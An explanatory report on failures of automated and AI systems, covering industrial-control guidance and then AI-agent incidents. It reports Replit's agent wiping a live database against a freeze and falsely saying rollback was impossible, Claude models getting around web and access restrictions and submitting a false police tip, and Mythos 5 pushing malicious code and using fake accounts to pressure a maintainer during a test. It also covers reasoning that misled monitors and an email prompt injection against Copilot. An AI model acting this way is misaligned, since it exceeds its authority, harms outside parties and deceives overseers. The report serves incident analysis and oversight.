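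The amount of evidence required depends on how much people rely on the output. A maintenance tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently checks everything it produces. If staff act on its output without such a check, it needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

One of EASA's questions, whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, applies directly to MCAS. Boeing's assumption about its pilots would have been a poor answer. An aircraft maker would still have to limit what a learned component can do when it is wrong, because testing alone cannot prove the very low failure rates that aviation requires.

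### AI in power stations and factories

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, and their guidance is voluntary.

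According to CISA, some modern industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. At higher levels of the control system, models are mostly used to advise operators, by flagging early signs of a fault or predicting when a machine will need maintenance. Companies typically use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

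CISA does not estimate how many plants use AI in each of these ways, and it illustrates the risks with a fictional case instead of a documented failure. In that case, a company wants AI to predict generator breakdowns 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. CISA lists only one risk of a wrong prediction, replacing equipment too early, although a missed breakdown could cost far more.

A fault in alarm software contributed to the blackout of August 14, 2003, in which about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without any notice, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that they were no longer receiving alarms. During that time, power lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the failures later spread to other parts of the grid. The software used no machine learning, but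 a learned fault detector could also fail silently. For example, a change in the production process could make its predictions less accurate without setting off an alarm.

CISA recommends sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. It also advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set performance thresholds below which they switch back to conventional automation or manual control. But operators who rely on AI for years can lose the skill to run the plant by hand, so they need to practise regularly.

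### Which safeguards carry over to learned systems

The three sectors limit damage in broadly similar ways, though not equally well:

| Safeguard | Finance | Aviation | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits outside the decision-making software | Capital limits, order checks and kill switches | Limits on how far automation can move a control | Safety thresholds and automatic shutdown |
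| Independent backup | Stopping trading | Duplicate sensors, and pilots who can fly without the function | Conventional automation and manual control |
| Compulsory investigation | Mainly when a firm may have broken a rule | After every fatal airline crash | Varies by industry and type of accident |

Hard limits carry over best to AI systems because they restrict what a system does, regardless of how it decides. A $100 million trading limit works equally well on a neural network and on Knight's Power Peg code. The limit must apply to the total, not just to each step. Most of Knight's trades were small, averaging about 100 shares, and each MCAS movement had its own limit, but in both cases repetition caused the harm. Limits are much less useful where harm has no simple measure, as with a wrong diagnosis.

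Backups can also work for AI systems if they are independent, which a second copy of the same model is not. CISA suggests checking an AI's output against separate temperature or vibration sensors, or the operator's senses. There must also be a safe state to fall back on. A trading firm can stop sending orders, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and shutting down a power station to protect it may leave a city short of electricity.

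Investigating a learned system is harder. The SEC could identify the server that the technician had missed, but a model's fault may be spread across millions of parameters and the data that produced them. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants. If the operator has kept the exact version of the model and its records, investigators can rerun it on the same inputs and then change one input at a time, which is an advantage over studying human error.

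An investigation also depends on someone reporting the event. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the Lion Air flight the day before the crash was itself a serious incident that required an investigation. Nobody opened one in time because the crew's report was incomplete.

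## How do AI agents fail in software and business operations?

Fixed rules made Knight Capital's SMARS and Boeing's MCAS repeat one harmful action. An AI agent instead uses a language model to choose each action based on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect every later choice. If an agent mistakes a live database for the test copy at step 3, the next 50 steps can all look sensible and still do damage.

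Mistakes are also harder to undo when an AI agent acts through tools. A person can ignore a bad draft but can't unsend an email, and can restore deleted records only from a backup. The same request can produce different results each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Small differences per step have large effects:

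| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The 37% estimate is often too low, because agents can notice a failed command or a broken test and try again. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the agent's chance of completing a 100-step task rises to about 90%. Errors also tend to cluster in hard tasks, which leaves more of the other tasks free of errors. For example, if 100 tasks of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, and ten hard tasks have ten errors each, the other 90 tasks have none. The average success rate is still 99% per step.

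Repair helps only when someone can undo the step. Suppose five of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as payments or deletions. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent gets all five right only 95% of the time (0.99⁵), however well it repairs the other 95. An operator gains most by requiring a person's approval for just those five steps, because an employee who has to approve all 100 will probably stop reading them.

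Retrying can cause trouble, because an agent that meets an obstacle may keep looking for a way past it when it should stop. If each attempt had a 1% chance of taking an unauthorised route, an agent that made 30 attempts would have a 26% chance of taking such a route at least once.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. According to his posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that no rollback was possible, but he recovered the data.

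When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced a message saying that it had "panicked" after a query returned nothing. A language model can write a plausible but inaccurate account of its own conduct, so the message is poor evidence of the cause. The deletion was possible because the agent had full access to the live data and the freeze existed only as a request in the chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised on X and said that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

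The public learned of the deletion because an unusually visible customer was already writing about the product every day.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was taking a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

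Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The harm was slight, but 81 days had passed since the tip was submitted, and a more convincing false tip could have occupied detectives for much of that time.

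Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups unintended actions by Claude into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

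Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip fits that description poorly, because nothing blocked the model and submitting the form was arguably what the test had asked for. The fault lay at least partly in letting a model practise on live websites. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company has since cut off web access in all its internal tests. It says it is also changing its training. Cutting off web access protects outsiders during tests, but a customer's agent may still need the web to do its job.

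### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with advanced models. In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

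The activity began on July 25. Three days later AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, states that an agent targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, gives a broader count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

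Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs using Mythos 5 were affected. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. If the two organisations counted in the same way, the other models together had one affected run out of 79. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in its other 34 runs, so a tester who had tried it five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

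Together with a fourth case that Anthropic found in its old records, these incidents came to light in very different ways:

| Case | Damage | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Live data deleted, later recovered | The customer, within days |
| False police tip, July 2026 | A false record, marked as spam | The developer, which told the police after 81 days |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | None known | The tester's security staff, after three days |
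| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Break-in to outside systems | The developer, after about seven months |

### Incompetence and exceeding authority

Brittleness is a failure of competence, but even a highly competent agent can exceed its authority:

| | Stayed within its authority | Exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task correctly | Ordinary success | Repaired the software with a colleague's password |
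| Did the task wrongly | Told a voter the wrong deadline | Deleted a live database during a freeze |

Only the left-hand failure is purely one of competence. The Replit case combines both faults, since deleting the data was a mistake and also violated an instruction to change nothing.

An investigator can often tell whether an agent misunderstood its limits by rerunning it with clearer information about what it may do. If the agent then stops, it had probably misunderstood them. If it carries on, a better understanding of the task would not have helped. In September 2026 Anthropic published experiments of this kind on earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

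Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it saw evidence that its surroundings were real, but it barely changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

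AISI's researchers found something similar in simulated repeats of their own incident. Mythos 5 often justified an attack by arguing, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

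These tests may be a poor guide to how an agent that handles invoices behaves, because the models were instructed to hack and their safeguards were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But in the milder October cases, agents worked around restrictions during tasks unrelated to hacking. Nobody has published how often agents do this when working for customers.

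The two faults need different remedies. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at finding ways around a restriction. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's, using permissions that the agent cannot waive. Replit's agent could not have deleted the records if it had been given read-only access to the live database.

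### The rates that exist

Few organisations publish failure rates for agents at work. One exception is OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often its agents completed research tasks without help from its staff. For chatbots, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products' answers on voting logistics before the US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The other figures in this table come from safety tests:

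| Measured by | What | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% done unaided, up from 23% in March |
| OpenAI | Monitoring training runs | 79% success |
| OpenAI | Writing code that serves models to users | 25% success |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Answers on voting logistics, October 2026 | 14% wrong or outdated |
| AISI | Mythos 5 in the July 2026 test | 21% of runs had unsanctioned actions |
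| Anthropic | Simulated repeat of a test with no permitted solution | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs for Mythos 5, and 30% for two newer models |

OpenAI's figures measure how often models succeed without help, so a 25% success rate does not mean that the other 75% of tasks caused incidents. In many of those tasks, a researcher may have corrected the work before anyone used it. The figures are also the company's own estimates, and they cover only tasks that its researchers chose to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers give harder tasks to better models, but overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid giving the models.

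On long tasks, a small difference in the success rate per step could produce the gap between 79% and 25%. If both kinds of work took 100 independent steps, success rates of 99.8% and 98.6% per step would be enough. Real tasks are less regular than that, but the calculation suggests why an agent can seem dependable to someone who watches a few steps and still fail most of its assignments.

The voting test measured single answers, not agents' actions, but the answers reached the public without anyone approving them. At the average error rate of 14%, a voter who asked five questions would have a 53% chance of at least one bad answer (1 − 0.86⁵) if errors were independent. About one answer in three was wrong for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every product answered the same number of questions, the error rates of the other four must have averaged between 7% and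 8%.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. The test cannot show how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place.

The safety tests deliberately create conditions in which a model might misbehave, so their rates do not apply to everyday use. Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much a rate can depend on which records are counted. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs with break-ins, or one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million records of many kinds found only those six and one that the company had already discovered since the first search, or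 one in 69 million. The second rate was much lower because most of the added records showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in of this kind could hardly have happened in them.

### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, for example one that plans, two that write code and one that reviews it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why such teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks.

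Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else, as people also do. Agents in teams checked less often, and they were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on. The drop in checking can outweigh the benefit of having more reviewers. If a single agent checks for a danger 90% of the time, and three agents in a team each independently check 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three checks is only 66% (1 − 0.7³).

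Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. Both measures make it clear who must check what. Knight Capital lacked that clarity when a technician skipped a server and nobody checked the work. Group chats and mutual criticism among the agents did not reliably help.

Pan and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that delegate to other agents. In some experiments, breaches of authority became more common as the chain of delegation grew longer, even where the team completed more of its tasks. A manager who looked only at completion rates would then prefer the longer, less safe chain. One agent may leave out an instruction such as "change nothing in the live system" when it summarizes the task for the next.

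Agents can also interfere with each other when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The problem comes from competing interests, so a safety lead inside one company's team would not solve it.

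### What an investigator needs

Investigators of an agent's failure have to find which part of a long chain went wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the user's request, the tools, and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The term does not imply a humanlike mind.

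Applied to the Replit deletion, their list of evidence would answer questions like these:

| Evidence | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Activity log: instructions, tool results, written reasoning and actions, with times | Was the freeze still in the text the model received when it ran the command? |
| Exact model version and settings | Does the same input produce the same deletion again, and how often? |
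| Change log | Did similar failures begin after an update? |
| Tools and permissions | Who gave the agent the power to delete live data? |
| State of the database before and after | What was lost, and did a backup exist? |

An agent's log is not enough to establish why it failed. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its test break-ins as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It had withdrawn that account by September, after its researchers reran the models from points within the incidents and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone. An outsider with only the log might well have made the same mistake, and could not have corrected it without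 access to the exact model.

Automatic monitors can be misled in the same way. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

Outsiders rarely get this evidence. It can include customers' private data, as well as instructions and software that the developer considers trade secrets, and it is often spread across several companies. The model's supplier knows what changed in the last update, the firm that built the agent has its tool records, and the customer knows which permissions it granted. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough information to trace a failure, especially when several agents work together.

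Some of the evidence is deleted or never stored. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip under such a 30-day policy, the supplier would have deleted its log seven weeks before the police heard about the tip. Longer storage would help investigators but expose more private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer only where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend money.

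Even a well-publicised fault can remain partly unexplained. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness but did not explain in its public notices why Copilot had followed the instructions, so outsiders could not tell whether the fix would also stop similar attacks.

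### How complete the public record is

The record is probably most complete for severe incidents during testing by developers that search their own logs. Even so, Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents. The company found the fourth, the January break-in, only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent research organisation that was about to examine the other three. A much larger search then found the same four and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first stage of that search had flagged, and a weakness in the model could affect both its conduct and its review. METR's investigation, with access to Anthropic's staff and confidential records, is a better check.

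Companies also may not publish everything they find. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names nobody else can check that the impact was minimal. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune. A developer that publishes nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for any, so comparing companies by their disclosures would penalise the more open ones.

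Public databases can preserve early accounts that are later revised. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1, describes three affected organisations and gives a badly configured test environment as the cause. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others. A researcher who counted causes from that entry would record a configuration error and miss the model's role.

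The largest gap in the public record is ordinary business use. Developers study their own tests closely, but a company whose agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, cancels the wrong order or weakens a security setting may never notice. If it does, it will usually fix the mistake without telling anyone, since few laws require a report and customers might lose confidence. The public cases are therefore probably a small share of agents' failures, and over-represent dramatic events and the few companies that publish. Nobody can say how small the share is, because neither the number of failures nor the number of tasks is public.
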